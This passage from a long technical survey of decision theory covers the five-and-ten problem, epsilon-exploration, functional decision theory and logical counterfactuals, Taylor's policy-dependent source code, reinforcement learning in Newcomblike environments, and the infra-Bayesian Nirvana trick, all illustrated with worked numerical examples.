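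The market picture shows how the failure can last. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the 10 will pay nothing if the agent takes it. The market cancels this conditional bet if the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets push the estimated value of the 10 down to 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader gets its money back and makes the same bet in the next round. Nobody can profit from the mistaken price, because a bet on the 10 counts only if the agent takes the 10. The market can therefore satisfy the definition of a logical inductor while the agent takes the 5 forever.

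### Epsilon-exploration

The agent can prevent this with *epsilon-exploration*, in which it takes each action with some small probability, ε, at times it cannot foresee, and learns from the results. The trader who bets against the 10 then loses money whenever the agent explores, and eventually can no longer control the price.

Exploration also keeps the denominator of the estimate from becoming too small. If ε is 0.01, an error of 0.002 in the numerator changes the estimated value by only 0.2, which is too little to confuse the 5 with the 10. However, an agent that already knows the 10 is better still takes the 5 in one round out of a hundred, and so loses 5 cents a round on average. A smaller ε reduces this loss but provides less evidence. With ε at 0.0001, the agent would try the 5 only about once in 10,000 rounds.

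An agent that explores is working as its designers intended, so an unusual action is not a sign of damage, unlike in the cosmic-ray case.

Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Suppose it knows that it explores in every hundredth round. In those rounds it learns that taking the 10 yields 10. In the other 99 it knows it is not exploring, so it may treat them as a separate kind of case in which it has never seen the 10 yield anything. It can go on believing that the 10 is worthless in ordinary rounds. Knowing that it is not exploring also lets it reason about its own choice as before, so the spurious proofs can return.

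One suggestion for keeping exploration unpredictable is that the agent should take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. For example, it could take the 10 whenever it gives the 10 a probability below 0.01. This is like the chicken rule, but with probabilities instead of proofs.

### When exploration gives the wrong answer

Some actions leave an agent no chance to learn from them. In the comments on the online survey by abramdemski and Garrabrant, Garrabrant notes that an agent without a reset button will sometimes explore something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. If it shuts itself off with probability 0.01 in each round, its chance of still running after 500 rounds is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

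Garrabrant describes a way around this for an agent that has a source of random numbers and can simulate worlds in which those numbers came out differently. With probability 1 − ε, the agent never explores, and learns from simulations of the worlds in which it does. This works only if the environment does not also learn from those other worlds. Otherwise, the environment might reward or punish the agent in one world for what it does in another, and comparing the worlds separately would give the wrong answer. The simulations must also be accurate about actions nobody has tried.

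Even when every action is reversible, exploring may show the wrong thing. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's code, and wants someone too honest to steal even if they could get away with it. But the interviewer may be unable to foresee a theft that results from random exploration, or may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing. To put numbers on this, let the job be worth 100 to the agent and let a theft bring it another 20:

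| | Interviewer expects honesty | Interviewer expects theft |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is honest | 100 | 0 |
| Agent steals | 120 | 0 |

Suppose the agent is normally honest and explores stealing in one round out of a hundred. It gets 120 when it steals and 100 when it does not, so it concludes that stealing is better and starts to steal regularly. The interviewer foresees the theft and does not hire the agent, so it gets 0. When the agent explores honesty, the interviewer still expects theft and the agent still gets 0, so exploring gives it no reason to return to honesty.

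The agent accurately observed what happens when a normally honest agent steals, but it used those observations to decide whether to become a habitual thief. The environment is policy-dependent, meaning it responds to what the agent generally does as well as to what it does in a particular round.

Garrabrant gives a related example, the game of *matching pennies*. The agent and a predictor each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if the choices match. The predictor knows the agent's probability p of choosing heads but not the choice itself. It picks heads if p is below 1/2 and tails otherwise, so the agent's chance of winning is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If the agent plays heads with p = 0.99, the predictor plays tails, and the agent wins only when it explores tails. If the agent switches to mostly playing tails, the predictor switches to heads, and the agent wins only when it explores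 heads. Exploring always makes the other choice seem to win every time, although the agent does best by playing each half the time, which wins half the games.

He also explains why exploration misleads the agent in such cases. If the agent's random numbers affect only its action, then acting on them is much like CDT's intervention on the action, which doesn't change other people's expectations. So a true source of randomness lets an agent follow CDT. This may appeal to someone who accepts CDT, but anyone who thinks the agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem has a reason to look for another way of learning.

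### Testing promises

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard of rationality that neither defines nor requires values for the actions an agent does not take. They call an agent that meets this standard a *boundedly rational inductive agent*. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

In this theory, a hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option that it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total, over all tests so far, of the reward minus the promise:

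record = Σ (reward − promise)

The agent must meet two requirements:

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to keep testing the hypothesis, and in the rounds where it rejects it, the record must fall without limit.

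In the five-and-ten problem, let taking the 10 give a reward of 1 and taking the 5 give a reward of 0.5. Suppose an agent always takes the 5 and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1" promises more in every round, so the agent must test it. Every test gives a reward of 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent never has grounds to reject it. The agent must therefore estimate 1 from some round on. Since its estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, it must take the 10 in nearly every round.

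A spurious belief that the 10 is worthless gives the agent no reason to ignore a higher promise that it has not tested, because a hypothesis makes promises only about the option it recommends. A hypothesis based on this belief can recommend the 5 and promise 0.5. If a hypothesis instead promises 1 for taking the 5, it falls short by 0.5 at each test, so its record keeps falling and the agent may reject it.

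### Building such an agent

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that one can build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis can bid up to the reward it promises or its current wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate. It pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so none is shut out forever.

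One suggested schedule gives hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose "take the 5 and get 1" is hypothesis number 1. It loses 0.5 each time it wins with a full bid of 1, so its allowance covers at most 14 such tests in the first 1,000 rounds and at most 28 in the first million. The agent never stops testing the false promise, but the tests become so rare that they hardly affect its average reward.

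Under the same schedule, the agent can be extremely slow to recognize a good hypothesis. Suppose "take the 10 and get 1" is number 10 on the list, and a hypothesis higher up reliably recommends the 5 and promises 0.5. Number 10 must save more than 0.5 before it can win an auction, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. Dividing the allowance by the square root of n instead of n also meets the conditions in the proof and shortens the wait to about 660 rounds. But this gives every hypothesis more to spend, including those that make false promises.

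An agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit needs slightly more time than that limit, so, like joint AIXI, it is not among its own hypotheses. This matters less here because the guarantees require only that some hypothesis promise high rewards and that those promises hold, not that any hypothesis describe the whole world correctly.

### What the agent can count on

The main guarantee applies when, in each round, the agent can quickly identify an option that yields a reward of at least L if taken, and can quickly calculate L, which may change from round to round. In the long run, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of L. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L. Because the option always yields at least L when taken, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often.

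A similar theorem covers payoffs that are fixed but too hard to predict. Suppose one option gives the value of a binary digit far into π (0 or 1), and another gives a certain 0.6. Bayesian decision theory only recommends calculating the digit. If no quick method predicts such digits better than chance, the agent of Oesterheld and colleagues learns to take the 0.6. But it has to learn this from repeated choices, and its first choice need not be correct.

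The guarantee also holds when an option's payoff depends on the agent's own choice. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option that pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options in advance would be in the position of the contrary agent D, because the option it expected to reject would always be worth more. But the risky option always pays 0 when chosen, while the safe one pays 0.5, so the agent learns to choose the safe option in nearly every round.

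Much of the theory of learning by trial and error judges an agent by its *regret*, the difference between what it earned and what the best single option would have earned. Regret requires payoffs for untaken actions, and in this example it gives odd results. The figures are averages per round:

| Agent's behaviour | Reward | Best single option would have paid | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
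| Always risky | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternates | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An agent that always takes the safe option earns the most, but has as much regret as one that always takes the risky option and earns nothing. An agent that alternates between the two options has the least regret, but earns half as much as the first. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an agent can keep its regret low if it has random numbers that are independent of its environment. But they object to requiring low regret, since minimizing regret can mean minimizing the agent's actual rewards.

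The agents that Oesterheld and colleagues describe usually choose as EDT would. If a predictor is always right, taking one box in Newcomb's problem always pays the million, so the agent learns to take one box. When two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, there are agents of this kind that settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee alone. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2, a player can guarantee itself only 1 by defecting, so steady cooperation qualifies. But many worse patterns also qualify, and the theory does not determine which one the players will reach.

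Whether the guarantee helps the security guard depends on how the interviewer makes the prediction. If the interviewer correctly predicts what the guard will do in each round, honesty always earns 100, so the guard can count on averaging at least that much. If the interviewer judges by the guard's general habits, an honest round earns nothing while the guard has a reputation for stealing. Honesty is then not guaranteed to earn 100, so the theorem does not ensure that the guard recovers from a bad habit.

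The standard is also *myopic*, because the agent learns to maximize the reward in the present round and ignores the effect on later rounds. The agent may learn to take a large reward now even if doing so makes all its later options worse. It also faces the same danger from irreversible actions as an agent that explores at random. If a hypothesis predicts a high reward for shutting down, the agent has to test it, but the guarantees assume that there is always another round.

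## Can the inconsistent case be replaced by a consistent one?

Someone who says "if the vase had not broken, the floor would be dry" drops the fact that the vase broke, and whatever depends on it, and keeps the rest of what they know. Otherwise they would be supposing a vase that is both broken and whole. An agent can do the same when it considers an action it will not take, by changing the supposed world until it is consistent with the action. The agent then avoids the dangers of exploring, because it never has to try the action. But there is usually more than one way to remove a contradiction, and the value of the action can depend on which one the agent picks.

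### Setting the action by hand

CDT removes the contradiction by *intervention*, which cuts the action off from its causes. In the version by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent has probabilities for a set of variables and a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The agent sets the action directly and recomputes only the variables it can reach by following the arrows from the action.

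For Newcomb's problem, the graph is roughly:

```
                  +--> prediction --> opaque box --+
predisposition ---+                                +--> payoff
                  +--> action ---------------------+
```

Carl follows CDT and can foresee that he will take both boxes. The predictor probably foresaw it too, so Carl thinks there is a 1% chance that the opaque box is full. To suppose that he takes only that box, he cuts the arrow from his predisposition to his action. No arrow leads from the action to the prediction, so the chance stays at 1%.

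The world he supposes is coherent, because a man predisposed to take both boxes could still take one for some other reason. But the predictor is supposed to be right 99% of the time, and in this world she is wrong 99% of the time. Cutting the arrow removes the conflict between Carl's predisposition and his action, but also the connection between his action and the prediction.

Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), the agent makes the cut further back. It chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where someone runs or predicts that procedure:

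```
                       +--> prediction --> opaque box --+
output of procedure ---+                                +--> payoff
                       +--> action ---------------------+
```

Fiona, who follows FDT, intervenes on the output. The prediction and the action both depend on it, so both change:

| Supposition | Chance that the opaque box is full | Expected payoff in dollars |
|---|---|---|
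| Carl takes one box | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Carl takes both | 0.01 | 11,000 |
| Fiona's procedure returns "one box" | 0.99 | 990,000 |
| Fiona's procedure returns "both" | 0.01 | 11,000 |

Fiona gets the same figures as an agent that follows EDT, but she does not treat her action as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference with the *smoking lesion problem*. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without the lesion. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and survival is worth 1,000,000. An agent that follows the standard form of EDT does not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Fiona smokes because the lesion neither runs nor predicts her decision procedure, so her chance of cancer is the same whatever the procedure returns.

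Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that matters to Fiona *subjunctive dependence*. When two working calculators add the same numbers, their outputs depend on the same sum, even if the calculators are on opposite sides of the universe. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent.

An FDT agent may also have to suppose something that contradicts what she sees. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only after predicting that the agent will leave the 1,000 dollars on seeing both boxes full. Fiona, an FDT agent, sees the million but reasons that if her procedure returned "both" in this situation, the second box would probably be empty, so she leaves the 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares defend her choice by pointing out that agents who would take both boxes hardly ever see the million.

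### What FDT leaves unformalized

Carl supposes something possible, since other causes could have moved his hand. Fiona supposes a logical counterfactual, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. They would ideally have an operator, "true", that takes any mathematical sentence and adjusts the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which it is true. They do not know how to define one, so they assume the agent already has a graph of what depends on its output. Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to infer the graph that FDT requires. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

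They also considered asking "What if I used a different procedure?" instead of "What if my procedure returned something else?" Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem uses procedure d and imagines using f. The predictor has predicted d, so the imagined switch changes the agent's action but not the prediction, unless the agent also imagines that everyone predicts d as if it behaved like f. To imagine that, the agent needs to know what would happen if d behaved differently, which is the question it was trying to avoid.

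In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good model of supposing the impossible. In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime and accepts everything that follows, including that there is a larger one. If Fiona reasoned this way, supposing that her procedure returns "both" would lead her to conclude that the opaque box is empty and also contains a million dollars.

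He also argues that her probabilities would violate the usual rules. She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while she supposes that her procedure returns "both". But arithmetic implies that it returns "one box", so she would be certain of some claims and reject what they imply.

The graph avoids the problem of the largest prime, because Fiona only follows its arrows and never works out what else the false output implies. But the result then depends on where the arrows go, and Schwarz thinks this is unclear too. A procedure also has outputs in other decisions, and other people may use it. In one of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure a child would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had returned "no child", he would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. So under FDT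 he should have the child, although nothing he does now can affect whether he was born.

### Reading the alternatives off the actual world

An agent would not need a ready-made graph if it could work out the dependencies from a description of the world. Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs*, begins with Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem, in which the world is a program without inputs. In outline, Nesov's version is:

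```
world():   if predictor() = 2, box = 0
           otherwise box = 1,000,000
           if agent() = 2, return box + 1,000
           otherwise return box
```

Here 1 stands for taking one box and 2 for taking both. The predictor's program may look nothing like the agent's, but the agent knows both programs give the same output.

One reader asked why the agent should not run this program once for each action, replacing the call to agent() with that action. But this would leave predictor() unchanged. If predictor() returns 1, substituting 1 gives 1,000,000 and substituting 2 gives 1,001,000. If it returns 2, the results are 0 and 1,000. The agent would therefore take both boxes, as Carl does, and end up with 1,000.

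Nesov's agent looks for proofs about the whole program instead. Since the two programs agree, it can prove:

(agent()=1 → world()=1,000,000) and (agent()=2 → world()=1,000)

It then returns 1. Nesov calls a sentence like this a *moral argument*, because proving it gives the agent a reason to act. The half about taking both boxes is true only because the agent doesn't take both. The half about taking one box correctly states what the agent gets.

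The agent derived from the program for the actual world what would happen if it took both boxes, so nobody had to specify it. The derived alternative is still inconsistent, because world() actually returns 1,000,000. In the discussion below the post, Nesov relies on the chicken rule to keep the agent from finding the contradiction before it acts.

The contradiction therefore still exists, but the agent cannot reach it. This is enough for a short program like this one. However, an agent can prove an absurd payoff without finding a contradiction, as the Peano arithmetic example showed. In a complicated world, it may also not have time to find the proofs it needs.

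### Denying that there are alternatives

In Jessica Taylor's example, a robot's source code "A" returns action X, but the robot had thought it could take action Y. In 2020 Taylor proposed two ways to understand this without imagining a world in which "A" returns Y.

According to *counterfactual nonrealism*, there are facts about which actions the robot takes and which observations it receives, but no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Before it acts, though, the robot does not know what it will do, so it can ask, for each action, what follows if it takes that action.

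Taylor explains the distinction with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is true for anyone who knows that somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, then someone else would have" implies that another assassin was ready to do it. A nonrealist agent uses only the first kind of conditional, "if I take the 10", and never the second, "if I had taken the 10".

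In *subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, Taylor applies this approach to the five-and-ten problem. The agent believes that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10, so it takes the 10. Taylor adds that the difficulty is making the agent part of the physical world, where a computer's action is the immediate cause of the bill being taken.

These conditionals are useful only until the robot knows that it takes X, because after that every sentence beginning "if I take Y" is true. An observer with more computing power may know the action before the robot takes it, and so cannot use them to judge whether the robot chose well. If the robot itself becomes certain too early, spurious proofs can return. Demski thinks a nonrealist would do better to use conditional probabilities, provided they are treated as basic rather than defined as ratios. He claims an agent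 could then avoid both spurious proofs and Troll Bridge, a problem the chicken rule does not solve.

### Supposing a different program

Taylor's other proposal, *policy-dependent source code*, lets the agent's program change along with its choice, because the same program cannot produce two policies. If the robot had taken Y after reading that its code was "A", its policy would have been different, and so would its code. Its code might have been "B", and then it would not have read "A". On this account, the robot's mistake was to imagine a different action while holding fixed what it had read about its code.

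This blocks the spurious proof. Suppose the agent has proved that program A takes the 5, and it is now considering the 10.

1. If it holds fixed that its program is A, then "I take the 10" implies that A takes the 10. This contradicts what it has proved, so any payoff follows, including 0.
2. If it lets its program vary, then "I take the 10" implies only that its program is not A. Program A still takes the 5, but the agent is supposing that it runs something else.
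3. There is no contradiction, so the proof about A does not make the 10 worthless. The agent can value the 10 by what it expects to receive in a world where it runs B.

Taylor concludes that such an agent does not need the chicken rule.

If the robot runs B, its programmers must have written B, so something earlier was different too. Demski suspected that changing the program only moves the contradictions further back, for example to a conflict between the program and the way its programmers work. Taylor answered that the changes end somewhere harmless, such as in different laws, initial conditions or random events. Dorr's account of choice under determinism also supposes a different past.

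Her proposal also answers Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for rejecting a change of procedure. If the programmers had written B, a predictor who later examined the robot would have examined B, so the prediction would change with the action. But if a distant twin runs A for unrelated reasons, supposing that the robot runs B may not change the twin's choice.

Schwarz similarly suggests that Fiona could just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This supposition is coherent because some possible agents are of that kind, but in making it she might no longer be following FDT.

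### Worlds in which the agent would choose badly

Demski objects that a consistent world may be misleading. Suppose an agent has often chosen between a left path that pays 10 and a right path that pays 5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine that its program goes right despite everything it has observed. The most probable universe containing such a program may be very different from the actual one. Perhaps this kind of choice is rare there, and the right path is likely to pay 100.

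Let q be the probability that the right path pays 100, supposing that the agent's program goes right. Otherwise it pays 5:

EU(go right) = 100q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 95q

This is more than 10 if q is above about 0.053, so a 6% chance of the strange universe would be enough to make the agent go right, where it would get 5. The agent overvalues this worse option because taking it would be a sign of a richer world, much as Eve undervalued the better option in the cosmic-ray case because taking it would have been a sign of damage.

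Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have the same problem. It is also strange to suppose that an agent's fixed code returns "right" when the agent is known to be an optimizer and left is obviously best. If the agent did go right, one would sooner conclude that it was not purely an optimizer.

Demski did not think this answered his objection. He worried that the payoff in a very different world has little to do with the decision at hand, however plausible that world may be. He developed the example with a series of programs that behave normally, except that program N goes right if it has made at least N choices and has gone right in at most 1/N of them. Suppose that the worlds containing these programs vary a great deal, and that one in ten is much richer than the actual world. Then we would expect to find a program in a rich world by about N = 10.

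Suppose this program is number 10. Once the agent has gone right in no more than a tenth of its choices, it can imagine being this program, which now goes right and does extremely well. Going right then looks attractive, so the agent does it until the share of right choices is back above a tenth. It never learns to go left consistently, although left has given the higher reward every time. With rewards of 10 for left and 5 for right, the agent loses about 0.5 a round on average. Demski said that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason.

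In her fuller reply, Taylor considers an agent that believes it maximizes some quantity, such as money, and supposes that it goes right. There are three possible explanations: going right maximizes money, the agent maximizes something else, or it doesn't maximize anything. In a logical counterfactual, the agent supposes that its money-maximizing code outputs "right", so going right must maximize money. Taylor finds this explanation the weirdest of the three. The agent in the LessWrong entry reasoned the same way when it concluded that the 5 must be the larger sum.

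Taylor makes a good case that her supposition is the less strange of the two. But a natural supposition can still give the wrong payoff, and a strange one can give the right payoff, as when someone imagines a world just like this one except that she turns right and finds 5 dollars. Taylor needs to show that the agent would estimate 5 for the right path, and her reply does not show this. She accepted that her approach has much in common with EDT and resembles the smoking lesion problem. Demski found the approach more plausible after the exchange, but still expected it to fail for the reason he had given. Taylor has since said that it works less well than she thought when she proposed it.

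### A choice that uses up its starting point

Taylor moved back towards counterfactual nonrealism after modelling the five-and-ten problem in *linear logic*, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced. In an ordinary proof, one can use an assumption many times or not at all. Lincoln, Shankar and colleagues explain in *Decision Problems for Propositional Linear Logic* that linear logic removes the rules that allow this, which gives it a built-in way to account for resources. For example, suppose a machine sells candy bars and gumballs for 1 dollar each. From "I have 1 dollar", one can prove "I have a candy bar" or "I have a gumball", but not both, because either proof uses up the dollar.

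In Taylor's model, the agent begins with a single "Start", which it uses up by taking a bill. M is its program:

```
take the 5:    Start → End + 5 dollars + "I took the 5"
take the 10:   Start → End + 10 dollars + "I took the 10"
```

"I took the 5"    → M returns 5
"I took the 10"   → M returns 10
```

The plus sign means that the agent gets all the items together. The sentences about what it took are ordinary, so it can reuse them. A proof in this system is also a plan, so the agent looks for the proof that leads from Start to the most money and carries it out, which here means taking the 10.

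In the model, the agent has two options while it plans, because it can construct a proof that uses the 5 or one that uses the 10. But it has only one Start, so it can get only one outcome, and the logic contains no fact about what the bill it left would have yielded. The agent also cannot use the link between its choice and M until it has acted, because it gets the sentence "I took the 10" only by taking the 10.

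Taylor also considers the case where the agent is certain beforehand that M returns 5. The agent could then plan to take the 10, derive that M returns 10, and reach a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including a payoff of 1,000,000 dollars. An agent that seeks the highest payoff it can guarantee would therefore take the 10, and it would have been wrong about M. If it instead avoided the 10 because a terrible payoff also follows, its belief would be true because the agent held it. The result depends on the agent looking for the best payoff it can prove, as some earlier proof-based agents do.

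For this reason, one commenter asked what linear logic added. He also warned against treating the program's output as something the agent can use only once, because in Newcomb's problem the agent needs it twice, for the prediction and for the choice of boxes. Taylor's model avoids this problem because it uses up only Start. Taylor answered that her model does not need an infinite search for proofs, handles multi-step decisions more neatly, and also works if the agent does not know its own code.

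*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a response to Taylor's model, attributes spurious counterfactuals to using the logical "if" where a decision needs the counterfactual one. If so, inventing a formal system that avoids them is not especially hard. This seems right for the small example, but the agent still needs accurate rules for what each bill yields, and Taylor's model takes those rules as given.

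### Whether the choice needs a metaphysics

In 2026 a dispute began over whether one can suppose such things without first deciding what is real. In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied considers a blackmailer who is almost always right about who will pay. The blackmailer threatens to reveal an embarrassing fact unless the agent pays 100 dollars, and he would not have made the threat if he had expected a refusal. Under FDT, the agent should refuse. Most people agree that it would have been good to become someone who refuses, but this agent already faces the threat and never had a chance to prepare.

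Schmied finds three ways to make sense of refusing:

- There are other branches of reality, and the agent's refusal prevents the blackmail there.
- There is one reality, and refusing changes the past or makes the present situation impossible.
- The agent may be the abstract computation that determines whether the blackmail happens, and not the person receiving the threat.

He is sympathetic to such claims but thinks that defenders of FDT should state them openly. One reply is that every decision theory already considers things that will not happen. Schmied answers that an agent following a standard theory can make its supposition true by choosing the action, while an agent following FDT imagines that its choice could make its current situation impossible.

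The researcher Wei Dai's original account of updateless decision theory explicitly described a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures, all of which may exist. But he thinks this metaphysical picture fails for logical counterfactuals, because it seems to make no sense to say that all impossible worlds exist, even if one can believe that all possible ones do.

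Another commenter thought none of this was necessary, because someone can have ordinary views about reality and still judge an action by whether it belongs to the most successful strategy. Schmied asked in what sense refusing is successful for an AI that someone creates and immediately blackmails, since refusing makes things worse for that AI. The commenter replied that the AI can change its own strategy within its model of the world, and that refusing gives the best result in that model. This is enough to rank the options, but the ranking depends on how the AI changes the model, so Carl and Fiona can agree about every fact in Newcomb's problem and still choose differently.

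Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* offers an alternative for people who want to avoid the metaphysics. The agent refuses because it is, in a sense, cooperating with its past self, which would have wanted it to refuse. Schmied considers this uncontroversial and sufficient in practice, though it does not help an agent that has no past self. One reader objected that the best decision procedure to adopt need not recommend the rational act, just as the best moral rules may sometimes require an act that does not have the best results. Schmied disagreed, saying that one cannot really discuss what is rational without getting into metaphysics. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the introduction to his series of posts, he says he will argue that the metaphysics FDT needs is true.

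## What if a hypothesis that mispredicts the agent is given the best possible payoff?

An agent can keep a hypothesis that mispredicts its choice, rather than repair it, and assign a payoff to the contradiction. If this payoff is very high and the agent judges each policy by its worst case, the contradiction never lowers a policy's value. This method is meant for *policy-dependent environments*, which respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions.

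### Learning in an environment that responds to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) begins with self-driving cars. Suppose a company tests a car by having it drive carefully on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the others, without other drivers knowing which. Careful driving may well come out better. But once many careful cars are on the road, people learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut in front of them. The company wanted to know the effect of a careful policy, but its test measured the effect of a careful day. The security guard who experimented with stealing made the same mistake.

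Bell and colleagues study *value-based* agents, which estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. In their model, the rewards and the next state depend on the present state, the action and the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action. The model specifies a reward for every action under every policy, including actions the agent never takes under that policy.

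In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the agent's probability p of taking one box. The expected rewards are:

one box: 10p  
both boxes: 10p + 5  
the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But for any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so an agent that compares actions moves towards taking both and ends up with 5. The result changes if the predictor foresees each individual choice with a fixed accuracy. The reward then depends only on the action, and an ordinary learner can learn that one box pays more.

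Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes is among the best actions for an agent that follows that policy. They prove that a value-based agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always takes the action it rates highest. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so such an agent cannot settle on the best policy.

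An agent that stops exploring may avoid this result, because its estimates for the actions it has abandoned can stay wrong. It can settle on taking one box if it never finds out that taking both would pay more, in which case it does well only because its estimate for taking both is wrong.

One ratifiable policy can also be worse than another. Suppose the agent plays a game against someone who draws actions from the same policy. Both get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing b is ratifiable because a single switch to a would earn 0, but it earns only half as much as always choosing a.

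A ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy have only small effects on the environment, but the agent may be unable to reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the man's policy, goes where he expects to find him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An agent that takes its favourite action almost all the time never mixes evenly, so it cannot settle on any policy. Agents that adjust their probabilities more smoothly can often find such a mixture, but Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which even these agents almost surely never settle.

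Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy as the agent, where a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. The agents kept switching between actions, and some took longer over each successive cycle. The researchers suspect that these agents never settle, but have not proved it. They note that learning the value of a whole policy, instead of each action, would in principle avoid these failures, though nobody yet knew how practical this was.

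### Planning for the worst case

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and decision-making that compares whole policies. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed it for agents whose world is too complex to be among their hypotheses (a failure of realizability). In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy treats being predicted as a special case of this problem, because an agent cannot, in general, predict its predictor.

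In the simplest form of the theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea about the others. A single probability distribution must also assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, and these may be badly wrong. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of *all* distributions under which the even-numbered bits are 0, which leaves the odd-numbered bits unconstrained.

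The agent has no probabilities for the members of the set. It values a policy π by the member that is worst for that policy:

V(π) = min EU(π, e), over all e in the set

The agent then picks the policy with the highest V. People who work on the theory often describe this as a game against "Murphy", an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and picks the worst environment the hypothesis allows.

The agent is pessimistic only within each hypothesis. It can give many hypotheses ordinary probabilities, take the minimum within each one, and then average the results. Suppose it gives 95% to a hypothesis about a slot machine and 5% to one on which a meteor may make everything worthless whatever the agent does. The second hypothesis adds 0 to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. Kosoy says that if the real world belongs to one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit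 it.

### The Nirvana trick

Worst-case planning alone does not lead the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the prediction could be anything, the worst case for taking one box is getting nothing, while taking both boxes guarantees 1,000 dollars. The agent needs a way to express that the prediction will match its policy, but its hypotheses describe only how an environment responds to actions.

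The *Nirvana trick* supplies the missing connection:

1. List every policy the agent could follow.
2. For each policy, write an environment in which the predictor has foreseen that policy and acted accordingly. The environment is the same whatever policy the agent really has.
3. Add a rule that if the agent ever departs from the policy foreseen in that environment, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives the best possible payoff, N.
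4. Put all these environments into one hypothesis, and value each policy by its worst environment.

Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids any environment that would send it to Nirvana. If N is high enough, he is left with the environment that predicts the agent correctly. In Newcomb's problem, the payoffs in dollars are:

| | Environment foresees one box | Environment foresees both boxes | Worst case |
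|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | N | min(1,000,000, N) |
| Agent takes both boxes | N | 1,000 | min(N, 1,000) |

With a very large N, taking one box is worth 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,000, so the agent takes one. The two cells that contain N replace the impossible payoffs of 0 and 1,001,000 in the usual table. N keeps these cells from affecting the choice and doesn't describe what would happen after a false prediction.

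The five-and-ten problem works the same way. One environment predicts that the agent takes the 5, and the other predicts that it takes the 10. Taking the 5 has a worst-case payoff of 5 and taking the 10 has a worst-case payoff of 10, so the agent takes the 10. A spurious proof made the better action look worthless because the agent would not take it, whereas here the same contradiction makes an action look too good, and taking the minimum over the environments removes that error.

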